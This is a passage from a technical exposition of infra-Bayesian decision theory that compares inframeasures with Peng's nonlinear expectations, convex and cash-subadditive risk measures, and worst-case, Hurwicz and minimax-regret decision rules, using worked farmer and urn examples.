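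For utilities between 0 and 1, the condition is equivalent to K(x)(1) ≥ 1, because concavity then gives K(x)(c) ≥ c·K(x)(1) + (1 − c)·K(x)(0) ≥ c. An a-measure of mass 0.9 therefore needs a constant of at least 0.1, as if the missing 0.1 of probability fell on an outcome with utility 1. An agent that assigns ruin utility 0 must therefore include it as an explicit outcome, rather than represent it by missing mass. If utilities can be any real number, an a-measure of mass below 1 fails the condition when c is large enough, and one of mass above 1 fails when c is sufficiently negative, so every a-measure must have mass exactly 1.

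The third condition allows kernels whose values are not continuous. Suppose x is a number from 0 to 1, and the next outcome is certain to be 1 if x is positive but completely unknown if x is 0. The expectation of f then drops from f(1) to the minimum of f at x = 0. The inframeasure at the previous stage must be applied to this discontinuous function, although inframeasures are defined only on continuous ones. Appel showed that an inframeasure extends uniquely to lower semicontinuous utility functions that are bounded below. The value of such a function is the supremum of the values of the continuous functions below it.

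### Union and intersection

An agent that doesn't want to put weights on two hypotheses can take the minimum of their functionals, min(ψ₁(f), ψ₂(f)). The corresponding set is the union of Ψ₁ and Ψ₂, since the adversary can pick from either. For the hypotheses with probabilities from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.9, the minimum is the lower expectation over probabilities from 0.2 to 0.9. This interval also includes probabilities between the two ranges, such as 0.5, but these are mixtures of probabilities in the union, so including them doesn't change the minimum. With equal prior weights, the same hypotheses gave an interval from 0.4 to 0.65.

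An agent that accepts both hypotheses should keep only the a-measures that belong to both canonical sets. The maximum of the two functionals is usually too low to represent this intersection, because it doesn't combine the two pieces of information. Suppose a ball is red, black or white, and an agent learns from one source that it is red with probability 1/3 and from another that it is black with probability 1/3. A bet that pays 1 on red or black has the value 1/3 given either source alone, so the maximum is also 1/3. Together, the sources imply that each colour has probability 1/3, so the bet is worth 2/3.

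The intersection corresponds to the least concave, monotone functional that is at least as high as both ψ₁ and ψ₂. Its value at f is the supremum of

pψ₁(f₁) + (1 − p)ψ₂(f₂)

over all p from 0 to 1 and all f₁ and f₂ with pf₁ + (1 − p)f₂ ≤ f. In the example, let p = 1/2, let f₁ pay 2 on red, and let f₂ pay 2 on black. Each is worth 2/3 under its own source, so the formula gives 2/3 for the combined bet.

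If two credal sets have no measure in common, the sources contradict each other, and for real-valued utilities the result is the functional that is always +∞.

### Why limits behave well

Suppose ψ₁, ψ₂, … are inframeasures on a compact space and, for every f, the values ψₙ(f) converge to a number ψ(f). Then ψ is also an inframeasure, because all four conditions are inequalities between a few values, and such inequalities still hold in the limit.

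Appel and Kosoy also defined a distance between infradistributions. It is the supremum over f of |ψ(f) − φ(f)|, divided by the largest of 1, the maximum absolute value of f, and the Lipschitz constant of f. The Lipschitz constant measures how fast utility changes between nearby outcomes. Including it in the divisor keeps point masses at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 close to a point mass at 1, as the weak topology requires.

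Convergence in this distance is stricter than convergence of values if utilities have no upper limit. For example, on a single outcome, the functionals min(t, n) converge to t for every t as n grows, but their distance from the functional t is always 1, since (t − n)/t approaches 1 as t grows. Appel later wrote that some of the early results about limits were wrong or used the wrong topology, and he replaced that part of the theory.

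For utilities between 0 and 1 on a compact space, the two kinds of convergence agree for 1-Lipschitz functionals. Utility functions with a Lipschitz constant above L contribute at most 1/L to the distance. The rest form a compact set, on which 1-Lipschitz functionals that converge at every point also converge uniformly.

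## The same functionals in economics, finance and imprecise probability

Economists, statisticians and financial mathematicians had studied most of these functionals under other names before 2020. The name depends on how the functional's value changes when we add a constant to the utility function or multiply the function by a positive number. For this comparison, we assume that the outcome space is compact, utilities can be any real numbers, and ψ(0) = 0.

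### Adding constants and changing the stakes

Appel and Kosoy call an inframeasure ψ C-additive if ψ(f + c) = ψ(f) + c for every function f and constant c. This holds exactly when every measure in the canonical set has mass 1. If all the masses are 1, then m(f + c) + b = m(f) + b + c for each a-measure (m, b), so the infimum also rises by c. Conversely, C-additivity implies ψ(c) = c, so an a-measure in the canonical set with mass λ and constant b satisfies λc + b ≥ c for every c, positive or negative. This is possible only if λ = 1. The converse argument uses only ψ(c) = c, so any inframeasure with this property for every c is C-additive.

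An inframeasure ψ is homogeneous if ψ(sf) = sψ(f) for every function f and every s > 0. This holds exactly when, for every measure m in its canonical set, the smallest constant b paired with m is 0. If these smallest constants are all 0, then ψ(f) is the infimum of m(f) over the measures, which scales by s because each m(f) does. Conversely, if ψ is homogeneous and (m, b) is in the canonical set, then sψ(f) = ψ(sf) ≤ s·m(f) + b. Dividing by s and letting s grow gives ψ(f) ≤ m(f), so (m, 0) is in the set too.

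Appel and Kosoy call an inframeasure with both properties crisp. It is the lower expectation of a credal set. They call it sharp if the credal set consists of all probability measures on some closed set of outcomes, so that the value of f is the minimum of f on that set. They call an inframeasure cohomogeneous if each mass and its smallest constant add up to 1, as if the missing probability fell on an outcome with utility 1.

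| Name | Masses | Smallest constants | Example on two outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| sharp | 1 | 0 | min(x, y) |
| crisp | 1 | 0 | min(0.25x + 0.75y, 0.75x + 0.25y) |
| C-additive | 1 | 0 or more | min(0.5x + 0.5y, 0.3x + 0.7y + 2) |
| homogeneous | at most 1 | 0 | min(0.5x + 0.5y, 0.4x + 0.3y) |
| cohomogeneous | at most 1 | 1 minus the mass | min(0.5x + 0.5y, 0.4x + 0.3y + 0.3) |
| none of these | at most 1 | 0 or more | min(0.5x + 0.5y, 0.4x + 0.3y + 0.6) |

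The last example is the farmer's functional with compensation of 2. The homogeneous example is her functional without compensation, and it isn't an infradistribution because it gives the constant 1 the value 0.7. If the Lipschitz constant is capped at 1, every homogeneous infradistribution is crisp, because full normalisation makes the smallest mass 1 and the cap prevents any mass from exceeding 1.

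### Peng's expectations

Peng (2010), in *Nonlinear Expectations and Stochastic Calculus under Uncertainty*, builds a version of probability theory on expectations instead of events. He works with losses, so he takes the largest expected value where a lower expectation takes the smallest. His functional E corresponds to ψ(f) = −E(−f). For him, a nonlinear expectation only has to be monotone and map every constant to itself. He calls it convex if it is also a convex functional, and sublinear if it is also subadditive and positively homogeneous.

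Sublinear expectations are crisp infradistributions with the sign reversed. Peng represents each sublinear expectation as a supremum of linear ones, using the same Hahn–Banach argument that proves the lower envelope theorem.

Convex expectations correspond in the same way to C-additive infradistributions. Suppose ψ is concave and monotone, and ψ(c) = c for every constant c. For t between 0 and 1, the function f + c is a mixture of f/t, with weight t, and the constant c/(1 − t), with weight 1 − t. Concavity therefore gives ψ(f + c) ≥ tψ(f/t) + c. A concave function on a line is continuous, so letting t tend to 1 gives ψ(f + c) ≥ ψ(f) + c. Applying this inequality to f + c and −c gives ψ(f) ≥ ψ(f + c) − c, so ψ(f + c) = ψ(f) + c. Together with monotonicity, this makes ψ 1-Lipschitz, as under Walley's axioms.

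Neither Peng's most general class nor the class of infradistributions contains the other. The functional max(x, y) is a nonlinear expectation in Peng's sense, but it isn't concave, so it isn't an infradistribution. The farmer's functional is an infradistribution, but Peng's class requires constants to keep their value, and this functional maps the constant 10 to 7.6.

One of Peng's examples is a box of 100 white, black and yellow balls. The owner reveals only that the numbers of white and black balls are equal and between 20 and 25. The probability of yellow is then between 0.5 and 0.6. A ticket that gains 1 on white and loses 1 on black has an expected value of 0 under every measure that fits this information. Adding it to another bet never changes that bet's value, although the ticket's payoff is uncertain.

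Peng's product of two expectations has the same formula as the direct product of infradistributions, and he too notes that order matters. He also proves a law of large numbers for sublinear expectations. Suppose an agent draws repeatedly from the box of balls, and the owner may change its contents between draws within the stated limits. For any continuous utility function of the proportion of yellow balls drawn, the lower expectation tends to the function's minimum between 0.5 and 0.6. The randomness of single draws averages out but the Knightian uncertainty about the box remains, so the limiting belief about this proportion is sharp.

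### Prices that depend on the stakes

If an agent with a crisp belief values one ticket at 5, it must value a thousand copies at 5,000. In *Convex Imprecise Previsions for Risk Measurement*, Pelessoni and Vicig object that such prices are unrealistic for large trades, because someone who has to sell a large holding quickly may get a lower price per unit.

Their convex previsions drop this requirement. On a linear space of utility functions, a convex prevision is a functional that is monotone, concave and translation-invariant (their term for C-additive) and gives 0 the value 0. For continuous functions on a compact space, these are exactly the C-additive infradistributions. Pelessoni and Vicig prove that every convex prevision has the form

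ψ(f) = min over p of (E_p(f) + α(p)),

where p ranges over a set of probability measures, α(p) is never negative, and α(p) = 0 for at least one p. Each pair (p, α(p)) is an a-measure of mass 1.

The C-additive functional in the table, min(0.5x + 0.5y, 0.3x + 0.7y + 2), behaves like one of their examples. A ticket that pays 10 on the first outcome is worth 5. Two tickets are worth 8 and three are worth 11, so each ticket after the first adds only 3. Convex previsions still avoid sure loss, so a bookmaker cannot use these falling prices to make a guaranteed profit.

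An agent that states prices commits itself to less under this theory than under Walley's. Suppose the agent has set only two prices, 5 for this ticket and 0 for a gamble that always pays 0. Walley's axioms then require it to pay 10 for two tickets. A convex prevision requires it to pay only 5, and it may value the second ticket at anything from 0 to 5.

Pelessoni and Vicig give a formula for the lowest prices compatible with those already stated, which they call the convex natural extension. In terms of ψ, it assigns f the supremum of

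s₁ψ(g₁) + … + sₙψ(gₙ) + inf(f − s₁g₁ − … − sₙgₙ),

where g₁, …, gₙ are utility functions that already have prices, and the weights sᵢ are nonnegative and add up to 1. For two tickets, the best choice puts all the weight on the single ticket, which gives 5 + min(10, 0) = 5. The extension from utilities between 0 and 1 to all real utilities, in the proof of the duality theorem, uses almost the same formula. It differs only in that it never adds a positive amount for the gap between f and the functions with known values.

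Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied had introduced these functionals to finance in 2002 as convex risk measures. A risk measure ρ(f) is the amount of money that a bank must add to a position f before a regulator will accept it. The corresponding value is ψ(f) = −ρ(f). El Karoui and Ravanelli (2007), in *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity*, restate Föllmer and Schied's representation theorem, according to which ρ(f) is the supremum of E_Q(−f) − α(Q) over probability measures Q. The smallest possible penalty is

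α(Q) = sup over f of (E_Q(−f) − ρ(f)) = sup over f of (ψ(f) − E_Q(f)).

This is the formula for b(m), the constant of a minimal point, so the constant of an a-measure is the penalty of a risk measure. A regulator who considers a model implausible gives it a large penalty, and the model then determines the value only of positions that would do very badly under it.

Economists derived the same functionals from preferences. Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini, in *Ambiguity Aversion, Robustness, and the Variational Representation of Preferences* (2006), weakened Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty independence. Under the weaker condition, if two acts are mixed with the same constant, the preference between the mixtures must stay the same when that constant is replaced by another, but may change when the mixing weight changes. The resulting agents maximise the minimum, over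 probability measures, of expected utility plus a penalty that depends on the measure.

In the ticket example, two tickets are worth 8, so the agent prefers a certain 9. If the agent mixes each option half and half with 0, the choice is between one ticket, worth 5, and a certain 4.5, so the agent now prefers the ticket. Gilboa and Schmeidler's condition forbids this reversal. The weaker condition allows it, but requires both values to rise by 2, to 7 and 6.5, if the agent mixes with a constant of 4 instead of 0.

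### A penalty based on entropy

A common choice of penalty is the relative entropy of Q with respect to a reference measure P, written KL(Q‖P). It is the expected value under Q of ln(Q/P), which is 0 if Q = P and positive otherwise. The functional is then

ψ(f) = min over Q of (E_Q(f) + KL(Q‖P)) = −ln E_P(exp(−f)).

To check the second equality on a finite space, let Z = E_P(exp(−f)), and let Q* be the measure with Q*(x) = P(x)·exp(−f(x))/Z. Substituting this into the definition of relative entropy gives

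E_Q(f) + KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖Q*) − ln Z.

The first term on the right has its smallest value, 0, when Q = Q*, so the minimum is −ln Z. The worst measure Q* moves probability away from good outcomes and towards bad ones.

Let P be a fair coin and let f be (0, 1), so the agent receives nothing on the first outcome and 1 on the second. Then ψ(f) = −ln((1 + e⁻¹)/2), or about 0.38, which lies between the worst case, 0, and the mean, 0.5. The minimising measure gives the second outcome a probability of about 0.27, so the expected payoff under that measure is about 0.27, and the penalty adds 0.11.

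| Payoff on the second outcome | Value | Value divided by payoff | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.49 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.380 | 0.38 | 0.269 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 0.07 | 0.00005 |

At small stakes, the agent values the bet almost as if it trusted the coin. As the stakes grow, the value approaches ln 2, or about 0.693, but never exceeds it. A crisp belief would give the same ratio in every row.

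This functional is an infradistribution, and it is C-additive because adding c to f multiplies exp(−f) by exp(−c). But the agent need not have any Knightian uncertainty. Since ψ rises whenever −E_P(exp(−f)) rises, the agent makes the same choices as a Bayesian who trusts P completely but is risk-averse about f, with final utility −exp(−f). When the prize is fixed, the value of a bet depends only on its probability of winning under P, so the agent never makes the choices that Ellsberg described. A penalty can therefore represent either distrust of a model or diminishing returns, and for this functional we can't tell which from the agent's choices.

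### Money now and money later

C-additivity is hard to justify if the agent pays for a position today and receives the payoff next year. Suppose we know only that the discount factor, which converts next year's money into today's, lies between 0.8 and 0.95. In El Karoui and Ravanelli's treatment, a cautious regulator then values a certain gain of 100 at 80 and a certain loss of 100 at −95. With a single outcome, the functional values a payoff of t at min(0.8t, 0.95t), which makes it a homogeneous inframeasure whose masses are the possible discount factors.

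Another of their examples uses the price of insuring a firm's losses to measure its risk of insolvency. Suppose a firm is equally likely to end the year with 50 or −20, and money grows by a factor of 1.25 over the year. The value is minus the discounted expected loss, −10/1.25 = −8. If the firm ends the year with 20 more in both cases, the value rises to 0, a gain of only 8.

El Karoui and Ravanelli therefore replace cash additivity, the financial name for C-additivity, with cash subadditivity. In terms of ψ, adding a constant c ≥ 0 to f raises ψ(f) by at most c. For a monotone functional, this is equivalent to the 1-Lipschitz condition on inframeasures, because for d ≥ 0, f ≤ g + d implies ψ(f) ≤ ψ(g + d) ≤ ψ(g) + d.

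Mathematicians outside finance also knew this equivalence. *Nonexpansive maps with surjective displacement* (2021) cites it for maps from n-dimensional space to itself. *Minimax representation of nonexpansive functions and application to zero-sum recursive games* (2016) extends similar relations, due to Crandall and Tartar, to more general spaces, including the continuous functions on a compact space.

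A single inequality combines monotonicity with the Lipschitz condition:

ψ(f) − ψ(g) ≤ max(0, sup(f − g)).

Pelessoni and Vicig show that a functional ψ is monotone and translation-invariant exactly when ψ(f) − ψ(g) ≤ sup(f − g). For an inframeasure, the upper bound is max(0, sup(f − g)) instead. If f is 3 lower than g at every outcome, a convex prevision must give f a value at least 3 lower than g's, while an inframeasure only has to give f a value no higher than g's.

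El Karoui and Ravanelli's dual theorem represents a cash-subadditive risk measure R as the supremum of μ(−f) − α(μ) over measures μ with total mass at most 1. Let ψ(f) = −R(f). Then

ψ(f) = inf over μ of (μ(f) + α(μ)).

The smallest penalty is α(μ) = sup over f of (ψ(f) − μ(f)). Taking f = 0 shows that α(μ) ≥ ψ(0), so the penalty is nonnegative if ψ is weakly normalised. The pairs (μ, α(μ)) are then a-measures, and the formula is the one in the duality theorem for inframeasures.

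The two theories use different spaces of functions. El Karoui and Ravanelli allow all bounded measurable functions, and their measures need only be finitely additive. But by the Riesz theorem, each such measure gives continuous functions on a compact space the same integrals as some countably additive measure. Taking the infimum of m(f) + b also extends an inframeasure to bounded measurable functions. On a compact space, inframeasures are therefore the negatives of cash-subadditive risk measures with R(0) ≤ 0, apart from the difference in function spaces.

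The complications on non-compact spaces also have counterparts in finance. *Time-consistency of cash-subadditive risk measures* (2015) uses continuity from above to characterise the risk measures that ordinary measures of mass at most 1 can represent. Continuity from above is close to the condition on decreasing functions that Appel used to repair the duality theorem. El Karoui and Ravanelli also consider continuity from below, which concerns increasing sequences. Like Appel's definition for general spaces, it excludes complete ignorance about a natural number.

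### One more outcome

El Karoui and Ravanelli prove their theorem by adding an outcome to the space, which represents a default by whoever owes the money. If u is the utility of a default, they extend the functional to

ψ̂(f, u) = ψ(f − u) + u.

Adding c to both f and u adds c to this value. Raising u alone by c adds c and lowers ψ(f − u) by at most c, because ψ is cash-subadditive, so the total does not fall. The extended functional is therefore monotone and C-additive. It is also concave, because ψ is, so the theorem for convex risk measures applies to it. Setting u = 0 recovers the original functional.

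Every inframeasure with ψ(0) = 0 is therefore a C-additive infradistribution on a space with one more outcome, applied only to utility functions that are 0 at that outcome. The missing mass of each measure becomes the probability of the added outcome. For the farmer, the extended functional is

ψ̂(x, y, u) = min(0.5x + 0.5y, 0.4x + 0.3y + 0.3u + 0.6),

and the added outcome is the flood. At u = 0, this formula treats the 0.6 as a penalty on the flood hypothesis. The farmer originally explained the same number as compensation of 2 with probability 0.3. Both readings give every crop the same value, so the functional cannot settle which is right.

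The added outcome also explains why the acceptable positions don't determine every inframeasure. For a convex risk measure, the acceptable positions are those with ψ(f) ≥ 0, and they determine the functional, as *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (2022) sets out. The value of f is the largest c for which f − c is still acceptable. For the farmer's constant pair (10, 10), this rule gives 10, since she accepts (0, 0) but no lower constant. But she values the pair at only 7.6, because subtracting c from both harvests doesn't subtract c from what she gets after a flood.

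### What Appel and Kosoy claimed as new

Appel and Kosoy described the first three theorems of their 2020 theory as fairly elementary, and thought that somebody had probably proved them in greater generality in convex analysis. They said they had discovered work on imprecise probability and Peng's book only after developing their own ideas. They claimed two main innovations. The first was adding extra data to sets of probability measures to get a dynamically consistent update rule. The second was their treatment of environments and the link to reinforcement learning.

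They were right not to claim that much of the basic theory was new. El Karoui and Ravanelli's paper essentially contained the central duality theorem for a Lipschitz constant of 1. Peng already had the direct product, and his definition of the distribution of a random variable is the pushforward formula. The 2021 definition allows larger Lipschitz constants, which cash subadditivity excludes. This adds no new preferences, because dividing a functional by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz functional that ranks utility functions the same way.

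The first claimed innovation therefore uses a kind of object that already existed. Convex risk measures had attached constants to probability measures since 2002, and cash-subadditive risk measures had attached them to measures with a mass below 1 since 2007. In that earlier work, the constants express how little an agent trusts a model. Appel and Kosoy instead used them to keep track of utility from outcomes that an observation has ruled out. This use also had a precedent in Gilboa and Schmeidler's updating rule, which Kosoy acknowledged is equivalent. Appel and Kosoy's contribution here is to combine the rule, the constants and the measures of varying mass in one formalism.

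The claim about reinforcement learning is stronger. The entry *infra-Bayesianism* in nLab, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, also describes the subject as a theory of reinforcement learning based on imprecise probability. Peng's law of large numbers concerns repeated draws, with no agent whose actions affect what it observes next. The risk measures value positions that an investor already holds or might buy. To turn such functionals into a theory of learning, Appel and Kosoy had to specify how an environment responds to a policy, what the agent believes after each observation, and when its results approach the best that its hypotheses guarantee.

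## The dispute over concavity and worst-case evaluation

Concavity commits an agent to worst-case evaluation. By the duality theorem, an agent whose functional meets the four conditions evaluates each utility function using the a-measure that gives it the lowest value. Many decision theorists also represent beliefs by sets of measures but use other rules to choose between options.

### Hedges and guarantees

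Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and a winning bet pays 1. Bets on red and on black each have a lower expectation of 0. An even mixture of the two pays 0.5 whichever ball is drawn, so its lower expectation is 0.5. Concavity requires the mixture to be worth at least the average of the two bets, so hedging never hurts. An agent that assumed the best case would value either bet alone at 1, and so would pay to undo the hedge.

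Paying to undo the hedge makes sense if the agent can choose the colour itself, because either bet is then worth 1. The argument from hedging therefore applies only to things outside the agent's control. To describe systems that an agent partly controls, Kosoy has studied what she calls ambidistributions, which are functionals that are monotone, homogeneous and C-additive but need not be concave.

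Another argument uses the convex hull of a set, which consists of the set's members and all their mixtures. Adding these mixtures doesn't change any lower expectation, so a worst-case agent makes the same present choices whether it uses the set or its hull. The concave functional therefore contains everything about the set that affects those choices. This supports using the functional to summarise the set for a worst-case agent, but it doesn't support adopting worst-case evaluation.

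Kosoy's main reason for using the worst case is that a lower expectation is a guarantee as long as the true measure lies in the credal set, so an agent that maximises it gets the highest guarantee available. A best-case value guarantees nothing, since the bet on red has a best-case value of 1 even if the urn holds no red balls. Kosoy told Filan that optimal performance in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, follows trivially, because the agent already plans as if it were playing one.

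But an agent may have to give up a lot of expected value to get a guarantee. Suppose one option has an expected value between 8 and 24, depending on which measure is true, and another yields 8.1 for certain. A worst-case agent takes the 8.1, giving up as much as 15.9 in expected value to avoid losing at most 0.1.

Such an agent might also seem unable to plan at all. In the worst case a person has a stroke within seconds, but people don't plan their days around that. Kosoy replies that the agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis and averages over hypotheses with a prior. Suppose a task is worth 10 if the agent stays healthy and 0 otherwise, while resting is worth 5 either way. Under a hypothesis of complete ignorance, the task is worth 0. If that hypothesis has weight 0.1, and one that limits the risk of a stroke to 0.001 has weight 0.9, the task is worth 0.9 × 9.99, or about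 9, so the agent chooses it over resting.

### Ignoring the data

The same reply is needed to a long-standing objection from statisticians, that worst-case rules can lead people to ignore data. Suppose a drug's effect lies somewhere between −1 and 1, giving no drug is worth 0, and a doctor will see the result of a noisy trial before she decides. Any plan to prescribe after some results has a worst-case value below 0, because a harmful drug could produce those results by chance. Never prescribing guarantees 0, so a doctor who follows the worst-case rule will not prescribe, whatever the trial shows.

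In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) prove a result of this kind for a large class of problems in which even unlimited data would not fully determine a treatment's effect. With normally distributed errors, ignoring all data is optimal under the worst-case rule.

A doctor who prescribes whenever the trial's estimate is positive does better when judged by how far she can fall short of what she would have achieved had she known the effect. If the noise is symmetric, she makes the wrong decision at most half the time, so on average she falls short by at most 0.5. A doctor who never prescribes can fall short by 1.

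An infra-Bayesian doctor can avoid the problem by treating an effect of 1 and an effect of −1 as separate hypotheses with equal prior weight. Following the estimate then has a positive value, because a positive estimate is more likely if the drug works. If she instead puts both effects into one credal set, she ignores the trial. So how much damage worst-case evaluation does depends on which possibilities an agent puts in the same set, which concavity does not determine.

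### Three rules and three crops

Suppose a farmer thinks the probability p of a wet summer is between 0.25 and 0.75 and must plant her whole field with one crop.

| Crop | Wet summer | Dry summer | Expected value at p = 0.25 | Expected value at p = 0.75 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beans | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| maize | 25 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| rice | 32 | 0 | 8 | 24 | 6 |

The worst-case rule, or maximin, selects beans, whose lower expectation is 14.

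Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted average of the best and worst cases. With equal weights, beans are worth 14, maize 15 and rice 16, so she plants rice. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he was mainly interested in the whole family of rules that consider only the best and worst cases.

Minimax regret, which goes back to Savage, compares each crop with the best crop under the same measure. At p = 0.75, for example, beans fall 10 short of rice. The rule selects the crop whose largest shortfall is smallest, which is maize.

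All three rules start with the same interval, so they disagree about choice and agree about belief.

Each alternative has a defect that maximin avoids. Under Hurwicz's rule, hedging between two bets can be worth less than making either one. Suppose a ball may be red, black or white and the agent knows nothing more. If the rule weights the best and worst cases equally, a bet that pays 1 on red and nothing otherwise is worth 0.5, as is the same bet on black. An even mixture of the two pays 0.5 on red or black and nothing on white, so it is worth only 0.25.

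Minimax regret can make a choice depend on an option that the agent doesn't take. Suppose the farmer can also plant millet, which is worth 0 in a wet summer and 33 in a dry one. The best expected value at p = 0.25 rises from 14 to 24.75, and the largest regrets become 10.75 for beans, 14.75 for maize, 16.75 for rice and 15.75 for millet. She now plants beans instead of maize, although she has learned nothing about the weather and doesn't plant millet. Minimax regret can also have infinitely many optimal plans. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that this happens if the data leave the effect of a treatment sufficiently open, and that all of these plans sometimes require a random choice.

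### Whether other rules reduce to maximin

Kosoy has argued that Hurwicz's rule needs no separate theory because an agent can get the same choice from maximin with a different credal set. Let t be the weight on the worst case, let a be the option that Hurwicz's rule selects, and let q be the measure in the set that is best for a. Replace every measure m in the set by the mixture tm + (1 − t)q. The lower expectation of any option f over the new set is

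t × (the lowest expected value of f) + (1 − t) × (the expected value of f under q).

The lower expectation of f over the new set can't exceed the Hurwicz value of f, because q may not be the best measure for f. The two are equal for a. Since a has the highest Hurwicz value, it also has the highest lower expectation over the new set.

For the farmer's original three crops, t = 0.5, a is rice and q is p = 0.75, so the new interval runs from 0.5 to 0.75. Rice then has a lower expectation of 16, maize 15 and beans 14. If she can also plant millet, it scores 16.5 under Hurwicz's rule and becomes the best choice. The best measure for millet is p = 0.25, so the new interval runs from 0.25 to 0.5. Rice still ranks second under Hurwicz's rule, with 16, but its lower expectation over this interval is 8, the lowest of the four. The construction preserves the best choice but not the ranking, and we have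 to know the best choice before we can construct the interval.

Kosoy's claim is mainly about priors that favour hypotheses with short descriptions. If the utility function is simple and t is not too small, the new set's description is almost as short as the old one's, so replacing the sets changes such a prior little.

Minimax regret fits inframeasures better, because their constants can represent regret. Let V(p) be the expected value of the best crop at p. Minimising the largest regret is the same as maximising

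ψ(f) = min over p of (E_p(f) + 24 − V(p)),

where 24 keeps the constants nonnegative. For beans, maize and rice, this is min(0.25x + 0.75y + 10, 0.75x + 0.25y), where x and y are the values in a wet and a dry summer. The functional is an infradistribution and gives the three crops 14, 20 and 18, which is 24 minus their largest regrets. Here maximin reproduces the entire ranking.

But the constant of 10 is needed only because the best crop does worse at p = 0.25 than at p = 0.75. Adding millet to the options almost removes that difference, so the constants have to change. The reduction therefore works for any fixed list of options, but the resulting a-measures can't be beliefs about the weather because they depend on the list.

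Kosoy has also tried to justify maximin by appealing to learnability. An agent using maximin can learn some natural classes of hypotheses that it couldn't learn under many other rules. Learning a class here means that, for each hypothesis in it, the agent's results approach the best that the hypothesis guarantees. But an agent can also learn such classes under Hurwicz's rule, so learnability does not favour maximin over that rule.

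### Belief and caution in one functional

If constants can represent regret, a functional may contain more than beliefs. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, had already made this objection to Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory. An agent with a larger credal set than another may have less information, or may have the same information and be more cautious. An economist who wants to know how a contract changes if one party becomes more cautious can't simply enlarge that party's set, because this may also change the party's beliefs.

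Their alternative gives the agent a probability for each measure. Suppose the farmer trusts two forecasters equally, one of whom says p = 0.25 and the other p = 0.75. Let E₁(f) and E₂(f) be the expected values of a crop according to each. She applies an increasing function φ to both and averages the results. If φ is a straight line, she is an ordinary Bayesian. If φ is concave, she dislikes crops on whose value the forecasters disagree. With φ(v) = −e^(−αv)/α, where α > 0 measures her caution, a crop is as good as a certain payoff of

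−(1/α) ln(½e^(−αE₁(f)) + ½e^(−αE₂(f))).

| Caution α | Beans | Maize | Rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14 | 14.88 | 15.68 |
| 0.07 | 14 | 14.14 | 13.87 |
| 1 | 14 | 10.69 | 8.69 |

Her beliefs are the same in every row, but her choice changes from rice to maize to beans. As α grows without limit, the values approach the lower expectations of 14, 10 and 8. Klibanoff and colleagues therefore describe maximin as the case of infinite aversion to ambiguity, their term for uncertainty about which probabilities are right.

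This does not take us outside the theory of inframeasures. By the entropy formula for convex risk measures, the value above is the minimum, over all weights w that the farmer could give the first forecaster, of

wE₁(f) + (1 − w)E₂(f) + KL/α,

where KL is the relative entropy of the weights (w, 1 − w) with respect to (½, ½). This is a C-additive infradistribution. But the constant attached to the first forecaster's measure is (ln 2)/α, which is 9.9 when α is 0.07 and 0.69 when α is 1. The a-measures change although the farmer's beliefs do not. Here, at least, the objection is correct.

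Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, try to recover the agent's belief from its choices. An agent unambiguously prefers f to g if the preference survives mixing both with any third option in any proportion. There is then a credal set C such that this holds exactly when f is at least as good as g under every measure in C. The agent's value for f lies between the lowest and highest expected values of f over C, and a coefficient between 0 and 1 measures how close it is to the lowest. For Gilboa and Schmeidler's agents the coefficient is always 1, so they are the most cautious agents with the same C.

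Real people are less consistent. Ghirardato and colleagues cite an experiment by Fox and Tversky in which 90 pedestrians in Berkeley would pay about $41 on average for a pair of complementary bets on the temperature in San Francisco, but only $25 for a similar pair on Istanbul. In other experiments, some people preferred the unknown odds. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2019) write in *Boolean Representations of Preferences under Ambiguity* that subjects often avoid ambiguity when the odds are moderate and seek it when the odds are small.

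To accommodate such patterns, Frick and colleagues drop uncertainty aversion from Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions and keep the rest. The value of a bet is then set by a game between two players, in which Optimism picks a credal set from a collection and Pessimism picks a measure from that set. If the collection contains only one set, this is maximin. Kosoy calls the functionals defined by this game ambidistributions and interprets them differently. The experiments show that concavity describes people's choices poorly, but they don't settle whether it is a good rule for choosing.

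Recovering beliefs from choices also has limits. Suppose the farmer's interval is 0.25 to 0.75 and she uses Hurwicz's rule with equal weights. With only two kinds of summer, the average of a crop's best and worst expected values is its expected value at p = 0.5. She chooses exactly like a Bayesian who is sure of that probability, so C contains only that one measure instead of her whole interval. Ghirardato and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish an agent who disregards ambiguity from one who perceives none.

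Kosoy's answer to the objection starts from the guarantee. Using a credal set means claiming that the true measure is in the set. For inframeasures in general, the guarantee depends on which measure is true. If (m, b) is an a-measure in the canonical set and m is the true probability measure, the expected value of f is at least ψ(f) − b. The farmer's regret functional for the first three crops assigns maize 20, so its expected value is at least 10 if p = 0.25 and at least 20 if p = 0.75. Both bounds equal the exact expected values. In this sense Kosoy regards such inframeasures as fuzzy sets of measures, to which a measure can belong by degrees.

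Another of her examples shows how this goes beyond ordinary belief. An agent has half a dollar and may bet any part of it at even odds on the next bit. With a credal set, the value of betting s on a given bit changes in proportion to s, so it is always optimal to bet everything or nothing. Suppose instead that the agent has two a-measures, a mass of 1 on the bit being 0 and a mass of 1/3 on its being 1, both with constant 0. (Kosoy used masses of 3 and 1, which give the same choices.) If the agent bets s on 1, the value is the smaller of 1/2 − s and (1/2 + s)/3, which is largest when the bet is 25 cents.

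That is a natural way to bet for someone who slightly suspects that the bit will be 1, but it's hard to say what fact about the bit the mass of 1/3 represents. Kosoy's reading explains what such an agent is guaranteed, but not why the agent should want that guarantee rather than another. That preference is at least partly a matter of caution.

### Options that no measure ranks

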